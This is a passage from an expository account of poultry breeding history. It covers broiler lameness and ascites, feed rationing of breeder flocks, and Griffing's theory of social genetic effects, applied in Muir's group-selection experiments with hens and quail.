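| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
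|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The new bird on new feed weighed 2,133 grams more than the old bird on old feed. Switching the bird accounts for 74% of that gain if both birds eat the old feed and 98% if both eat the new feed. The average is 86%, in line with the 85 to 90% that researchers usually credit to genetics. The share depends on the feed because the two improvements reinforce each other. Modern feed added 39 grams to the old bird but 546 grams to the new one, which needed a rich diet to reach its growth potential.

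Havenstein's 1957 flock and Zuidhof's descended from the same Canadian stock. After decades in separate places, they weighed 578 and 586 grams respectively at six weeks on modern feed. The unselected flocks had evidently not drifted far, which is reassuring about the method.

### Lameness, heart failure and sudden death

Havenstein's team had published an earlier comparison, in 1994, of the 1957 strain and a commercial broiler of 1991. Rauw and colleagues report that 9.7% of the modern birds had died by 42 days, against 2.2% of the old ones. Boyd puts the difference lower, at up to three times. After the third week, most of the modern birds that died had leg problems, ascites or "flip-over", in which an apparently healthy bird convulses and dies on its back. The researchers also found tibial dyschondroplasia, a plug of cartilage at the top of the shin bone that has failed to turn into bone,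 in 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the old ones. The modern birds' lesions were much larger.

Rauw and colleagues point out that the two strains had different ancestors, so some of the gap might predate the selection. Experiments that compare selected lines with each other or with a control partly avoid this problem. In one such experiment, by Ferry Leenstra, 28% of males from a line selected for weight at six weeks had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% of males from a line selected for efficient use of feed. Mortality was 7.4% in the weight line and 2.0% in the feed-efficiency line. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of an unselected control flock.

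Ascites is an accumulation of fluid in the abdomen. A fast-growing bird needs a lot of oxygen, so its heart pumps harder to push blood through the lungs. Pressure builds up, the right side of the heart enlarges and begins to fail, and fluid leaks out of the congested liver. Farmers first saw the disease at high altitudes, where the air contains less oxygen. From about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at low altitudes, including sea level, and in the Netherlands deaths from it rose along with growth rates.

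The best measurement of lameness on ordinary farms came later, in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008). Toby Knowles and colleagues watched 51,000 birds walk in 176 commercial flocks in the United Kingdom and scored each from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% scored 3 or worse, which the researchers counted as poor walking, and 3.3% could barely walk. These figures leave out the lamest birds, which farmers had already culled. Breeders had been working on leg health for years by then, so the survey doesn't show how bad lameness had been at its worst. It also included no unselected strain, so the comparison with 1957 has to come from experiments like Havenstein's.

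### The parents' hunger

A broiler lives for about six weeks, but its parents have to live for more than a year and produce fertile eggs. The parents carry the same genes for growth and appetite, so if they eat as much as they want, they become too heavy to breed well.

The best evidence of how selection changed appetite comes from White Plymouth Rocks that researchers split into two lines, selecting one for high and the other for low weight at eight weeks. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed day-old chicks. Low-line chicks could take 150% more than they ate by choice, but high-line chicks could take no more because they were already eating until their guts were full. In another experiment, researchers damaged the part of the brain that limits appetite. Low-line hens became obese, as expected, but high-line hens did not, which suggests that selection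 had already disabled this limit on their appetite.

The high-line hens ovulated more often than the low-line hens, but poorly timed ovulations caused them to lay double-yolked, soft-shelled or shell-less eggs. Defective eggs made up 17.1% of the high line's eggs, compared with 2.4% of the low line's. In a separate line of broilers selected for weight for 15 generations, the share of fertile eggs that hatched fell by about 1.1 percentage points per generation.

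Companies dealt with this by rationing the parents' feed. Savory, Maros and Rutter (1993), in *Assessment of Hunger in Growing Broiler Breeders*, found that young birds on a commercial programme ate only a quarter to a half of what they would have eaten freely, and were strongly motivated to eat at all times. Rationing restored fertility but left the birds chronically hungry. No breeder intended this, and the problem is hard to solve because full feeding makes the birds obese and less healthy.

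Rationing also removed a check on selection. If overweight parents had kept producing few chicks, the companies would have had to select less strongly for growth or accept the loss of eggs. Turkey breeders removed a similar check. Their males became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, so the breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination. Rauw and colleagues note that this allowed intense selection for weight to continue. In both cases the companies fixed the reproductive problem that cost them money, while the birds' discomfort, which had no price, persisted or worsened.

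### What feed, light and drugs contribute

Lameness in broilers depends on how the birds are kept as well as on their genes. Knowles and colleagues recorded about 150 details of how farmers managed each flock and looked for those associated with poor walking. Birds walked worse when they were older or more crowded, had shorter nights, ate whole pellets, or got no whole wheat in their feed. Walking also varied with the strain of bird. Most of these factors are connected with growth rate. Farmers had often kept the lights on nearly round the clock so that the birds would keep eating, and longer nights give them less time to eat and more to rest. Whole wheat dilutes a concentrated ration. The researchers concluded that farmers could reduce lameness by changing such practices, but would probably get slower growth and less meat.

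This was a survey, so it cannot prove that any single practice caused the lameness. Flocks that had received no antibiotics walked worse, probably because some lameness comes from bacterial infections of bones and joints rather than from growth.

Broiler farmers had used antibiotics since the early 1950s, after experiments at the company American Cyanamid found that small doses in the feed increased chicks' weight gain by 10% or more. By the 1970s, practically all commercial poultry in the United States received antibacterial drugs in their feed. Boyd reports that drugs helped the industry hold deaths at around 5%, and that companies also used better sanitation and restricted feeding to compensate for the birds' genetic weaknesses. He doubts that such measures could solve the underlying problem, but they did make it less visible to breeders. A company can plan for a 5% death rate, and the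 rate can stay constant while the birds become more dependent on careful management.

### Shared genes or a shared budget

Textbooks give two mechanisms by which traits become genetically correlated. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits. In linkage, separate genes lie so close together on a chromosome that animals usually inherit them together. The formula for correlated response does not explain why two traits are correlated, or why the correlation is so often unfavourable.

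Rauw and colleagues, who reviewed over a hundred studies of broilers, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows, favour a deeper explanation, resource allocation theory. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so whatever it uses for growth is unavailable for bone, immunity or coping with stress. J. M. Rendel suggested in 1963 that such competition could produce negative genetic correlations. Goddard and Beilharz developed the idea in 1977 by adding up the resources that an animal's traits require and multiplying the traits' contributions to its success in nature.

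Suppose an animal divides 10 units of resources between growth and everything else, and its success is the product of the two. Natural selection favours an even split, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. A breeder who rewards only growth might push the split to 8 and 2, which gives 16. With 3 extra units from richer feed or a cleaner barn, the animal could keep growth at 8 and put 5 into the rest. But if breeders go on rewarding growth alone, the next generations will put the extra units into growth as well. Rauw and colleagues expect the traits left out of the breeding goal to lose resources first.

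The two explanations overlap, since a gene that diverts nutrients from bone to breast affects both traits and is therefore pleiotropic. The dispute is over whether the correlation comes from particular genes, which breeders might replace with better ones, or from a resource limit that every fast-growing bird will reach. If it comes from particular genes, it should be much the same in good and bad conditions, and any correlation due to linkage should fade as the chromosomes recombine. If it comes from limited resources, it should worsen as production rises or conditions get harsher, and ease when the animal gets more of whatever is scarce.

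Some of the evidence fits a resource budget well. In dairy cows, studies using data from before 1970 found little or no link between milk yield and poor fertility. After 1975, when yields were much higher, studies found an unfavourable link more often. Fixed genetic effects would not produce that pattern, but the data came from farm records, and changes in how farmers managed their best cows may have contributed. High-yielding Western breeds also struggle to stay healthy and fertile in the tropics, where heat and disease make extra demands on them. Among broilers, ascites is the clearest case. The scarce resource is oxygen, and the disease appeared first at high altitudes, where the air has less of it, then spread to lower altitudes as the birds' demand for oxygen increased.

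Leg problems fit this theory less well, at least if the scarce resource is food. Practices that give birds less to eat, such as longer nights, are associated with better walking. Leenstra's results also fit poorly, since the line selected for low feed use per gram of growth had far healthier bones than the line selected for weight. A more likely cause is that the body becomes heavy before the bones have matured. Time could be treated as the scarce resource instead, but the theory becomes difficult to test if researchers can choose a new resource for each disease.

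Zuidhof's team found no difference in heart size between 1957 and 2005 birds of the same body weight, and the modern birds had larger livers. Boyd writes that protein for the breast comes at the expense of the internal organs, and Havenstein's team did find that the heart and lungs had shrunk as a percentage of body weight. But hearts grow more slowly than bodies, so any large chicken has a proportionally smaller heart than a small one. On the growth curve that Zuidhof's team fitted for modern males, a bird five times as heavy has a heart about a third smaller in proportion. The breast seems to have gained at the expense of the drumsticks and, since 1978, of fat. Although the modern bird's heart is the right size for its weight, the bird is much younger than a 1957 bird of that weight and is growing several times as fast.

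Breeders have reason to care which explanation applies to each trait. If a budget produces a genetic correlation, selection can worsen that correlation, and an index that protected a trait in one decade may fail to protect it in the next. A binding budget would also mean that any gain in health reduces growth. The budget does not look that tight for walking, at least, because at the correlation of 0.48 that Kapell and colleagues found, genetic differences in weight account for only about a quarter of the genetic variation in gait (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

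Rauw and colleagues recommended that breeders put health and a long productive life into the breeding goal and accept slower gains in production.

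## Laying hens selected one at a time, 1950s–1981

Breeders of laying hens had egg number in the breeding goal and could count eggs exactly, but their test environment did not match farm conditions. They commonly tested hens alone in single cages, or ranked them as individuals, while farmers kept hens in groups. Testing a hen alone measures how well she lays, but not how she affects the laying of hens housed with her.

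### Why breeders tested hens alone

When several hens share a cage, staff can't easily tell which hen laid which egg. Single cages solve that problem, and egg breeders were still using them decades later. *Genetic evaluation of pure-line and cross-line performance in layers* (2010) compares pure-line hens recorded in single cages with crossbred hens in group cages, for which the researchers had to work partly with cage averages.

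The theory of the time gave breeders little reason to worry about how hens affected one another. In the 1940s, Lush calculated how much weight to give a hen's own record and how much to give her family's average. The weights depended only on heritability, and the lower it was, the more the family's average counted. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), a review from Purdue University and the US Department of Agriculture, points out that this calculation treated animals housed alone and animals housed together the same way, which assumes that no animal affects another's performance.

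That assumption fails in a farm cage. The conventional American cage holds five to nine hens, with 412 to 438 square centimetres for each, about 70% of a sheet of letter paper. A hen there must compete for the feed trough and cannot escape a cage-mate that attacks her.

### Pecking and beak trimming

In feather pecking, one hen pecks at another's feathers or pulls them out. If she breaks the skin, other hens may peck at the wound until the victim dies. Poultry scientists call this cannibalism. Farmers limit the damage by trimming the ends of the hens' beaks and dimming the lights. Trimming injures tissue and, according to the Purdue review, exposes billions of chickens a year to acute or chronic pain.

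Beak trimming also hid the problem from the selection records. A hen with a blunted beak may peck as often as before but does less harm, so her cage-mates survive and lay. The breeder then sees no reason in the records to select against her or her family. Rationing the feed of broiler parents had a similar effect, because it prevented the losses that would have led breeders to select against the underlying trait. Breeders who used single cages had even less evidence of pecking, since a hen caged alone has no other hens to peck.

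*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers counted bouts of feather pecking, selected against them, and significantly reduced the behaviour after three generations. Breeders could have recorded pecking too, but watching hens takes far too long for a commercial programme. Recording pecking also misses part of the genetic influence on deaths from cannibalism, which depend on the victim's genes as well as the pecker's.

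### Egg selection and dominance

The geneticist William Muir and the poultry behaviour researcher James Craig reviewed the evidence on this mismatch in *Improving Animal Well-Being Through Genetic Selection* (1998). In the experiments they covered, lines selected for egg production became more aggressive or more dominant, meaning they more often won contests for rank. *Genetic selection for poultry behaviour*, a welfare review, also links selection for early maturity and egg production to increased aggression in hens.

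Muir and Craig also reported that families ranked differently in single cages and in nine-hen cages, so a breeder who selected hens on their single-cage records would choose some of the wrong parents for nine-hen cages. The ranking would have stayed the same if crowding had reduced every family's egg production by the same amount. Broiler breeders face the same problem when they test birds on a clean site and sell them to dirtier farms.

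The most direct evidence came from lines that researchers had bred for dominance. These hens laid well alone but badly in groups. Because the researchers had selected for dominance and egg production changed as a correlated response, the result supports the idea that dominance, or something inherited with it, reduces laying in a group. A breeder who tested these hens in single cages would have kept them as good layers.

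Dominance is an odd trait to breed for because it is relative. Every contest between two birds has one winner and one loser, so genes that raise a hen's chance of winning lower her opponent's by the same amount. Ellen and colleagues note that selection therefore cannot change the average number of wins. Breeding from winners may still produce hens that fight harder. In one set of cattle data, social dominance had a heritability of 0.12 by the usual calculation, but the variation available for selection fell to 0.01 of the total when the researchers also counted each animal's effect on its rivals.

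### Griffing's model

The theory for this situation was already available. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, extended the mathematics of selection to animals that affect one another. Breeders now use a later notation, which Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007), in *Multilevel selection 1*, helped to establish. For a hen i in a cage of n hens, the record is

Pᵢ = Dᵢ + Σ Sⱼ + Eᵢ

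Dᵢ is the hen's direct effect, the heritable part of her record that comes from her own genes. Each Sⱼ is the social genetic effect of one cage-mate on her, and the sum runs over all n − 1 cage-mates. Eᵢ covers everything not inherited.

A hen's own S does not appear in her record. It appears in the record of each of her cage-mates. The total effect of her genes on the flock, which geneticists call her total breeding value, is therefore

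Dᵢ + (n − 1)Sᵢ

Three quantities describe the flock's genetics: σ²D, the variance of direct effects; σ²S, the variance of social effects; and σDS, the covariance between the two. The covariance is negative if hens that do well tend to harm their cage-mates.

Suppose a breeder puts unrelated hens together at random and keeps those with the best individual records. The response depends on how closely a hen's record goes with her total breeding value. Her record contains her D, but the social effects in it come from other hens' genes and reveal nothing about her own. The response is therefore proportional to the covariance between D and D + (n − 1)S:

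σ²D + (n − 1)σDS

This can be negative. If it is, a breeder who keeps the best layers gets a next generation that lays worse.

Now suppose the breeder ranks whole cages and keeps every hen from the best ones. A cage's total contains both the direct and the social effects of its members. The response is proportional to

σ²D + 2(n − 1)σDS + (n − 1)²σ²S

This is the variance of D + (n − 1)S, so it cannot be negative. Selection by cage can be slow, but its expected response does not go in the wrong direction as long as farmers keep the hens in cages of the same size.

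A hypothetical flock shows how much depends on the number of hens. If σ²D = 1, σDS = −0.15 and σ²S = 0.05, the correlation between direct and social effects is −0.67.

| Hens per cage | Individual selection | Selection by cage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | −0.05 | 1.35 |
| 12 | −0.65 | 3.75 |

The harm a hen does to each cage-mate is the same in every row, but she has more cage-mates in the lower rows. Individual selection works with up to seven hens in a cage and backfires with eight or more.

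These figures show the direction of the response but not its relative speed, because the gain also depends on how much the records vary for other reasons, and individual records and cage totals vary by different amounts. Suppose the non-inherited part of each record has a variance of 9. At a selection intensity of 1, with gains measured in standard deviations of D, individual selection in four-hen cages then gains 0.17 per generation and selection by cage gains 0.09, although both have 0.55 in the table. Selection by cage is slower here because a good hen among three unrelated hens has little influence on the cage's total. In twelve-hen cages, individual selection loses 0.20 and selection by cage gains 0.30.

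The example also assumes that a hen affects each of eleven cage-mates as much as she would affect each of three. Ellen and colleagues think that for most traits the effect on each group-mate is probably smaller in larger groups. The formula is therefore not a sound basis for predicting a catastrophe in a barn of several thousand hens.

### Selecting in one group size and farming in another

The record of a hen caged alone is D + E. Selecting on it improves performance at the test site each generation, in proportion to the 1.00 in the first row. If farmers keep the same stock in cages of twelve, performance there changes in proportion to D's covariance with D + 11S, which is −0.65, so the farmers' flocks get worse while the breeding company's records improve. Real hens are more complicated, because a hen caged alone also has no chance to show how well she avoids being pecked.

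Selection by cage loses its guarantee under the same conditions. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, examined selection in groups of one size when the results are judged in groups of another, and found that neither method can guarantee a non-negative response. In the invented flock, the expression is −0.25 when a breeder selects the best pairs of hens for farms with twelve-hen cages. With two hens to a cage, a bad neighbour lowers only one other hen's record, which is too little to offset the advantage she gains from being a bad neighbour.

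Griffing (1969), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, then derived an index that combines a hen's own record with those of her group-mates and gives the largest possible response, which is never negative. Its coefficients can look perverse. For the invented flock in twelve-hen cages, with the same non-inherited variance of 9, the index sums the records of a hen's eleven cage-mates and subtracts about twice her own, so it favours a hen that laid poorly among good layers over one that laid well among poor ones. Selection on this index gains 0.44 per generation, compared with 0.30 for selection by cage. But the index requires a separate record for every hen in a group and good estimates of all three genetic quantities, and breeders who tested hens in single cages had neither.

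### Did commercial hens get worse?

In the model, individual selection can backfire. Whether it did so in commercial flocks depends on the covariance between direct and social effects, and estimates of this differ. For survival in crossbred hens, which farmers keep, Ellen and colleagues list correlations between direct and social effects of −0.37 to −0.83. In the pure lines that breeders select, the estimates run from −0.31 to 0.18 and are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

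Social effects seem to matter for survival, whatever their correlation with direct effects. They account for 33% to 87% of the heritable variation in survival time among hens in flocks with cannibalism. A standard analysis attributes each hen's survival to her own genes alone, so in some of these flocks it misses most of the heritable variation a breeder could use.

Craig and Muir made a more direct comparison using a commercial strain, the Dekalb Delta. They kept part of an initial sample as an unselected control. According to the Purdue review, they sampled the strain again 20 years later, after the company had continued selecting it for productivity in single cages. In single cages, the newer hens laid significantly more than the controls. In twelve-hen cages, with intact beaks and full light, 89% of the newer hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the controls.

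Those conditions were meant to let the pecking develop fully, whereas farmers would have trimmed the beaks and dimmed the lights. Griffing's model shows how such measures could conceal the deterioration. If trimming cut every social effect in the invented flock to a third, σDS would shrink to −0.05 and individual selection in twelve-hen cages would have a value of 0.45. The breeder would see trimmed flocks improve steadily while the same selection made hens with intact beaks worse.

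Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles of Single Comb White Leghorn*, dispute the idea that selection for eggs changed hens' behaviour. They compared three strains that Canadian researchers had formed in 1950, 1959 and 1972 and kept without selection, along with a commercial strain from the 1990s. The 192 hens lived six to a cage, and observers recorded their behaviour until they were 90 weeks old. The strains did not differ in aggression, submission or feather pecking, and the pecking they saw looked more like grooming than attack. An earlier study had also found no difference between strains in physiological signs of stress.

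Anderson and colleagues also question the premise of the mismatch. They write that breeding companies had selected for survival in competitive multiple-bird cages as well as for egg production, which should have adapted hens to living with other birds.

Their experiment was small, with only two sets of four cages per strain, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The observers also used only cages in which the number of hens stayed constant, which presumably excluded any that lost birds to cannibalism. Still, this is evidence against a general rule that hens that lay more eggs are more aggressive. Both experiments could be right, since they used hens from different companies and cages of different sizes. In the invented flock, individual selection still improves performance in cages of six but reduces it in cages of twelve.

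### Kashyap's index and flightiness

A breeder concerned about behaviour could also record it and include it in the index. Muir and Craig describe one such attempt, by Kashyap and colleagues in 1981. The index gave a negative weight to flightiness, a hen's tendency to panic and flee, so that selection would favour calmer birds. Flightiness still rose, and by more than theory predicted.

A negative weight makes a flighty hen less likely to become a parent, all else being equal, but her other traits may more than make up for it, so flightiness could still rise. Leg soundness declined in the same way in the invented flock selected for body weight and soundness, even though soundness had a positive coefficient in the index. If flightiness has a similarly unfavourable correlation with egg production, a modest negative weight will slow its rise without reversing it.

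This doesn't explain why the rise was larger than predicted. The estimates behind the prediction may have been wrong, or the correlations may have changed during selection, which would make this a case of the slippage that Dickerson named in 1955. Because this was a single experiment, the difference could also be due to chance.

Social effects are another possible explanation, because one frightened hen can frighten the rest of the cage. Suppose each hen passes on a tenth of her inherited flightiness to each of eight cage-mates. If selection raises the direct effect by one unit, average flightiness in the flock rises by 1.8 units: 1 from each hen's own tendency and 0.1 from each of her eight cage-mates. A prediction based only on direct effects would be 1 unit. This is conjecture, but it shows how a breeder could estimate a hen's own tendency correctly and still underestimate the change in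 the flock.

Kashyap's result is more troubling than a simple omission for anyone adding a neglected objective to a score, because his group had recognized the trait, measured it and given it the right sign. A breeder who has done all that still has to check the trait in the next generation.

### Putting relatives in the same cage

Breeders can correct much of the problem in Griffing's model without observing behaviour or estimating social effects. They can house relatives together. If r is the relatedness between cage-mates (0.25 for half sisters, 0.5 for full sisters), the response to individual selection is proportional to

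r × (expression for selection by cage) + (1 − r) × (expression for individual selection)

If the hens are unrelated, r is 0 and only the individual expression remains, while if they are genetically identical, r is 1 and individual selection gives the same value as selection by cage. In the invented flock with twelve hens to a cage, half sisters give 0.25 × 3.75 + 0.75 × (−0.65) = 0.45, and full sisters give 1.55. The result is negative when relatedness is below about 0.15, which is slightly higher than the relatedness of first cousins.

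Housing related hens together helps because a hen with genes for harming her cage-mates then lives with hens that are likely to carry the same genes. They harm her in turn, which worsens her own record. The breeder can still rank hens by their individual records, which now contain some information about each hen's effect on others.

Ellen and colleagues used published genetic estimates to predict how one generation of selection, at an intensity of 1, would change survival in flocks with cannibalism. The figures are in days:

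| Hens and method | Unrelated cage-mates | Half sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbred, individual selection | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred, selection by cage | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |
| Purebred, individual selection | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, selection by cage | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |

In the crossbreds, housing full sisters together changes the effect of individual selection from an eight-day loss in survival to an eight-day gain. In the purebreds, where the estimated covariance was positive, individual selection improves survival even among unrelated hens, and housing relatives together only speeds the improvement. Selection by cage also benefits from relatedness, but the breeder then keeps or rejects whole families, so inbreeding rises faster unless the breeder limits how many parents come from each family.

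Muir and colleagues (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, tested how relatedness among cage mates affects selection in Japanese quail. They selected two populations for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to rank birds in both. The birds lived in cages of sixteen, grouped by half-sib family in one population and at random in the other. Over 18 rounds of selection, each equivalent to a fifth of a generation, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages. In the random cages it rose by 0.13 grams per round, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Mortality was also lower in the family cages (6.6% versus 8.5%), although the birds were not selected for survival.

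## Hens selected by cage, 1982 onward

Griffing's theory gave breeders a way to improve social behaviour without watching any hens. They could house each family together, then keep or reject the whole family on its joint performance. James Craig and colleagues reported the first attempt in laying hens in 1982. It failed, probably because their hens had trimmed beaks and lived in mild conditions, so a bad cage-mate could do little harm.

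In the invented flock from the previous section, with intact beaks and cages of twelve half sisters, selection by cage at an intensity of 1 would gain 0.85 per generation, measured in standard deviations of the direct effect. If beak trimming cuts every social effect to a third, the gain drops to 0.19. An experiment lasting a few generations could easily miss a gain that small.

### The Purdue experiment

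*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a second attempt, which began at Purdue University in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. This time the conditions allowed the harm to occur. The hens had untrimmed beaks and lived in bright light, nine to a cage at first and twelve later. All the hens in a cage had the same father, and Muir bred from the whole family or from none of it. An unselected control line, with about as many breeding birds as the selected line, was housed one hen to a cage.

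Muir first selected families on egg mass, the total weight of eggs a family produced. Later he gave equal weight to the rate of lay and the number of days the hens survived. He did not score pecking or aggression, but under either criterion a family that injured its own members lost eggs and days, and so was not selected to breed the next generation.

| Selected line, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
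|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By generation 6, the selected hens in crowded cages died at about the same rate as control hens caged alone (9.1%), where no other hen could peck them. Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would not reduce deaths further.

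Eggs per hen housed rose by 160%. The hens survived about twice as long and laid about 30% faster while they were alive, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came from longer survival. A farmer who already prevents most of these deaths by trimming beaks and dimming lights should expect a much smaller gain in eggs.

The published accounts disagree about how many hens died in generation 2. Muir's paper gives 68%, while Muir and Craig's 1998 review gives 30.6%. The other figures in Muir's paper support 68% for a full year. Hens in generation 6 survived 348 days on average, so the test lasted at least that long. If the test was equally long in generation 2 and only 30.6% of the hens died, the survivors alone would have brought the average to at least 241 days (0.694 × 348), but the actual average was 169. Perhaps the lower figure covers a shorter period. The two accounts also differ on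 egg weight, which Muir's paper describes as unchanged. His totals support this, averaging 56 grams per egg in generation 2 and 57 in generation 6.

### The comparison in generation 7

After seven generations, the researchers put hens from the selected line into the same two kinds of cage as hens from the control and commercial lines discussed in the previous section. All the hens had intact beaks and full light. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the Purdue review by Muir and two colleagues, reports the results.

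| Stock | Deaths by 58 weeks, twelve-hen cages | Egg production, single cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial line | 89% | highest |
| Unselected control | 54% | lowest |
| Line selected by cage | 20% | in between |

In twelve-hen cages, the selected line laid the most eggs and had the fewest deaths. A company that had compared the three stocks only in single cages would have chosen the commercial line on the basis of accurate records.

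Selection by cage also improved traits that the score did not include. Ellen and colleagues report that the selected hens had better plumage than the other two stocks but did not differ significantly in body weight. Fewer of the selected hens died when exposed to heat, although surviving heat has no obvious connection with pecking.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, reported more mixed results. In the twelve-hen cages, selected hens fought and threatened each other less than control hens did, and control hens less than commercial hens. The researchers replaced birds that died, so the commercial cages received the most newcomers, and some of the extra fighting there may have been over rank. On tests of fear, the selected and control hens usually did not differ. In staged contests between pairs of birds, selected hens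 were no less aggressive than controls, and selected males were more aggressive and dominant than control males. The selection criterion had measured how hens get on with their sisters and provided no information about how males treat one another.

### How much of the gain came from selection

The main experiment had one selected line and one control, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of selection from genetic drift, the random change that occurs in any small flock. In a sister experiment, reported in *Selection for Reduction of Beak-Inflicted Injuries Among Caged Hens*, Craig and Muir (1993) addressed this problem by using three selected and three unselected strains for two generations. They housed pullets six to a cage, in sire families of 30 or 36, and chose families by the number of days hens lived without an injury from another hen's beak.

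Estimates of family heritability from the starting flock were only 0.05 to 0.17, and none was significantly different from zero. The realized heritability, which is the response divided by how far the selected families exceeded the average, was 0.65. This makes it unlikely that the main result was due to chance in a single line.

Year-to-year changes in conditions are harder to rule out. The control line lived in single cages until generation 7, so it cannot be used to check whether survival in the crowded cages had improved for some other reason, such as better feed or a milder summer. Deaths from cannibalism vary a great deal for such reasons. Ellen and colleagues found a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation at two sites, and an 18% difference between batches hatched in different weeks and kept in the same surroundings. Differences of that size could account for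 part of the fall from 68% to 8.8%, though hardly all of it.

Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, which Muir called his most surprising finding. In the first generations, the response was larger than the selection differential, as if heritability exceeded 1. Griffing's model allows this, unlike the ordinary breeder's equation, because a hen from a gentle family is gentler herself and also lives among gentler hens, and both raise her record. However, a year with good conditions would have produced the same pattern.

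The comparison in generation 7 avoids this difficulty because all three stocks lived in the same kind of cage during the same months. The selected line descended from the control, so the difference between 54% and 20% is the best single estimate of the effect of selection by cage. The difference also persisted in a cage of a different size from the one in which selection began, which Griffing's theory does not guarantee.

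The commercial line's 89% is much weaker evidence about what the breeding company had done. Nobody had bred that line to live with intact beaks in full light. Its relationship to the control is also uncertain. The Purdue review describes the control as a sample of the same commercial strain taken 20 years earlier. But *Selection and beak-trimming effects on behavior, cannibalism, and short-term production traits* (Kuo, Craig and Muir, 1991), published while the experiment was running, traces the control and the selected line to the North Central Randombred, another White Leghorn population. A 20-year gap also fits poorly with an experiment that began in 1982 and a comparison published in 1996, unless someone sampled the control well before 1982. If the 1991 paper is right, the commercial line and the control had different ancestors, and some of the difference between 89% and 54% may predate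 the company's selection.

### The "super chicken" story

A simpler version of the experiment became famous outside poultry science. ProSocial World (2016), an organization that applies evolutionary ideas to human groups, says Muir ran two parallel experiments. In one, he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, who turned out to be the biggest bully, and within several generations he had "a strain of psychopaths". In the other, he bred from the best cages.

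The 1996 papers describe a commercial strain, an unselected control and one line selected by family, but no line bred from the best hen in each cage. Muir may have encouraged the confusion, since his 2013 quail paper refers to a direct comparison of individual and group selection from the same base population. The company had tested its hens one to a cage, so none could have earned a good record by suppressing her cage-mates. Griffing's model predicts that selecting the best hen in each cage can backfire, but the Purdue hens instead illustrate the mismatch between testing hens alone and housing them in groups.

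In a popular talk, the business writer Margaret Heffernan introduced the phrase "super chickens" for the aggressive birds. Muir told the magazine Purdue Alumnus that the phrase should refer to the other group, the "super breed" in which all the hens get along.

### Quail and the value of housing relatives together

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel's experiment with Japanese quail compared two populations at the same time, which the hen experiment did not do for most of its course. Weight rose about ten times as fast in cages of half siblings as in cages of birds assigned at random. In the sixth round, a bad batch of vitamin supplement made weights fall sharply. Both populations ate the same feed, so the researchers could remove the effect of the dip by comparing them round by round.

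Competition mattered because sixteen birds shared a trough 15 centimetres long, which staff filled once a day with just enough feed. The aim was heavier birds, but survival indirectly affected the score because a bird that died before weighing counted as zero grams.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* gives the estimates needed to apply Griffing's model to real birds. The variance of direct effects was 24.6, the variance of social effects 1.04 and the covariance between them −1.2. With sixteen birds to a cage, the expression for individual selection is

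24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

and for selection by cage it is

24.6 + 30 × (−1.2) + 225 × 1.04 = 222.6

Each social effect is small, but a bird has fifteen cage-mates, so the variance of these effects is multiplied by 15², or 225. Almost all the heritable variation in the flock's weight therefore lay in how birds affected one another, and individual selection among unrelated birds could barely act on it. The total heritable variance is even larger than the observed variance in the birds' weights, which is about 165. The predicted gain from these estimates was about 0.1 grams per round in the random cages and 1.8 in the family cages. Neither prediction differed significantly from the observed result.

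In a companion experiment, the researchers kept unrelated quail together, estimated each bird's direct and social effects separately, and selected on an index of the two.

| Method | Gain per round (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary breeding values, random cages | 0.13 ± 0.40 g |
| Direct and social effects estimated separately, random cages | 0.52 ± 0.25 g |
| Ordinary breeding values, family cages | 1.30 ± 0.31 g |

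The index gained less than half as much as the ordinary calculation did in family cages, although in theory it should use the information in the records as well as any method can. The Purdue review suggests that errors in the estimated variances caused the shortfall, and that selection also changed the quantities the index relied on. The quail paper reports that the index did significantly better than the ordinary method in random cages, but that claim looks weak because the difference of 0.39 grams is smaller than its standard error of about 0.47.

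In the companion experiment, the researchers also selected a line on direct effects alone. After 23 rounds, this line had gained no weight and its mortality had increased by 0.32 deaths per hatch, according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a study of growing rabbits that reviews the quail work.

A breeder can use the method without selecting whole families. In the quail paper's calculations, a breeder who houses half siblings together gets nearly the full benefit by giving each cage-mate's record a fifth of the weight of the bird's own. With unrelated birds, the same weight gives more than half of the benefit, and a weight of about four fifths gives nearly all of it. Giving cage-mates' records less weight also lets the breeder keep birds from more families, which slows inbreeding.

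### A trial inside a breeding company

Egg breeders had tried to select against deaths before, with little success. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives three reasons. The heritability of mortality is only 3% to 10%. Many hens are still alive when the test ends, so the breeder does not know how long they would have lived. And conventional methods ignore each hen's effect on her cage-mates.

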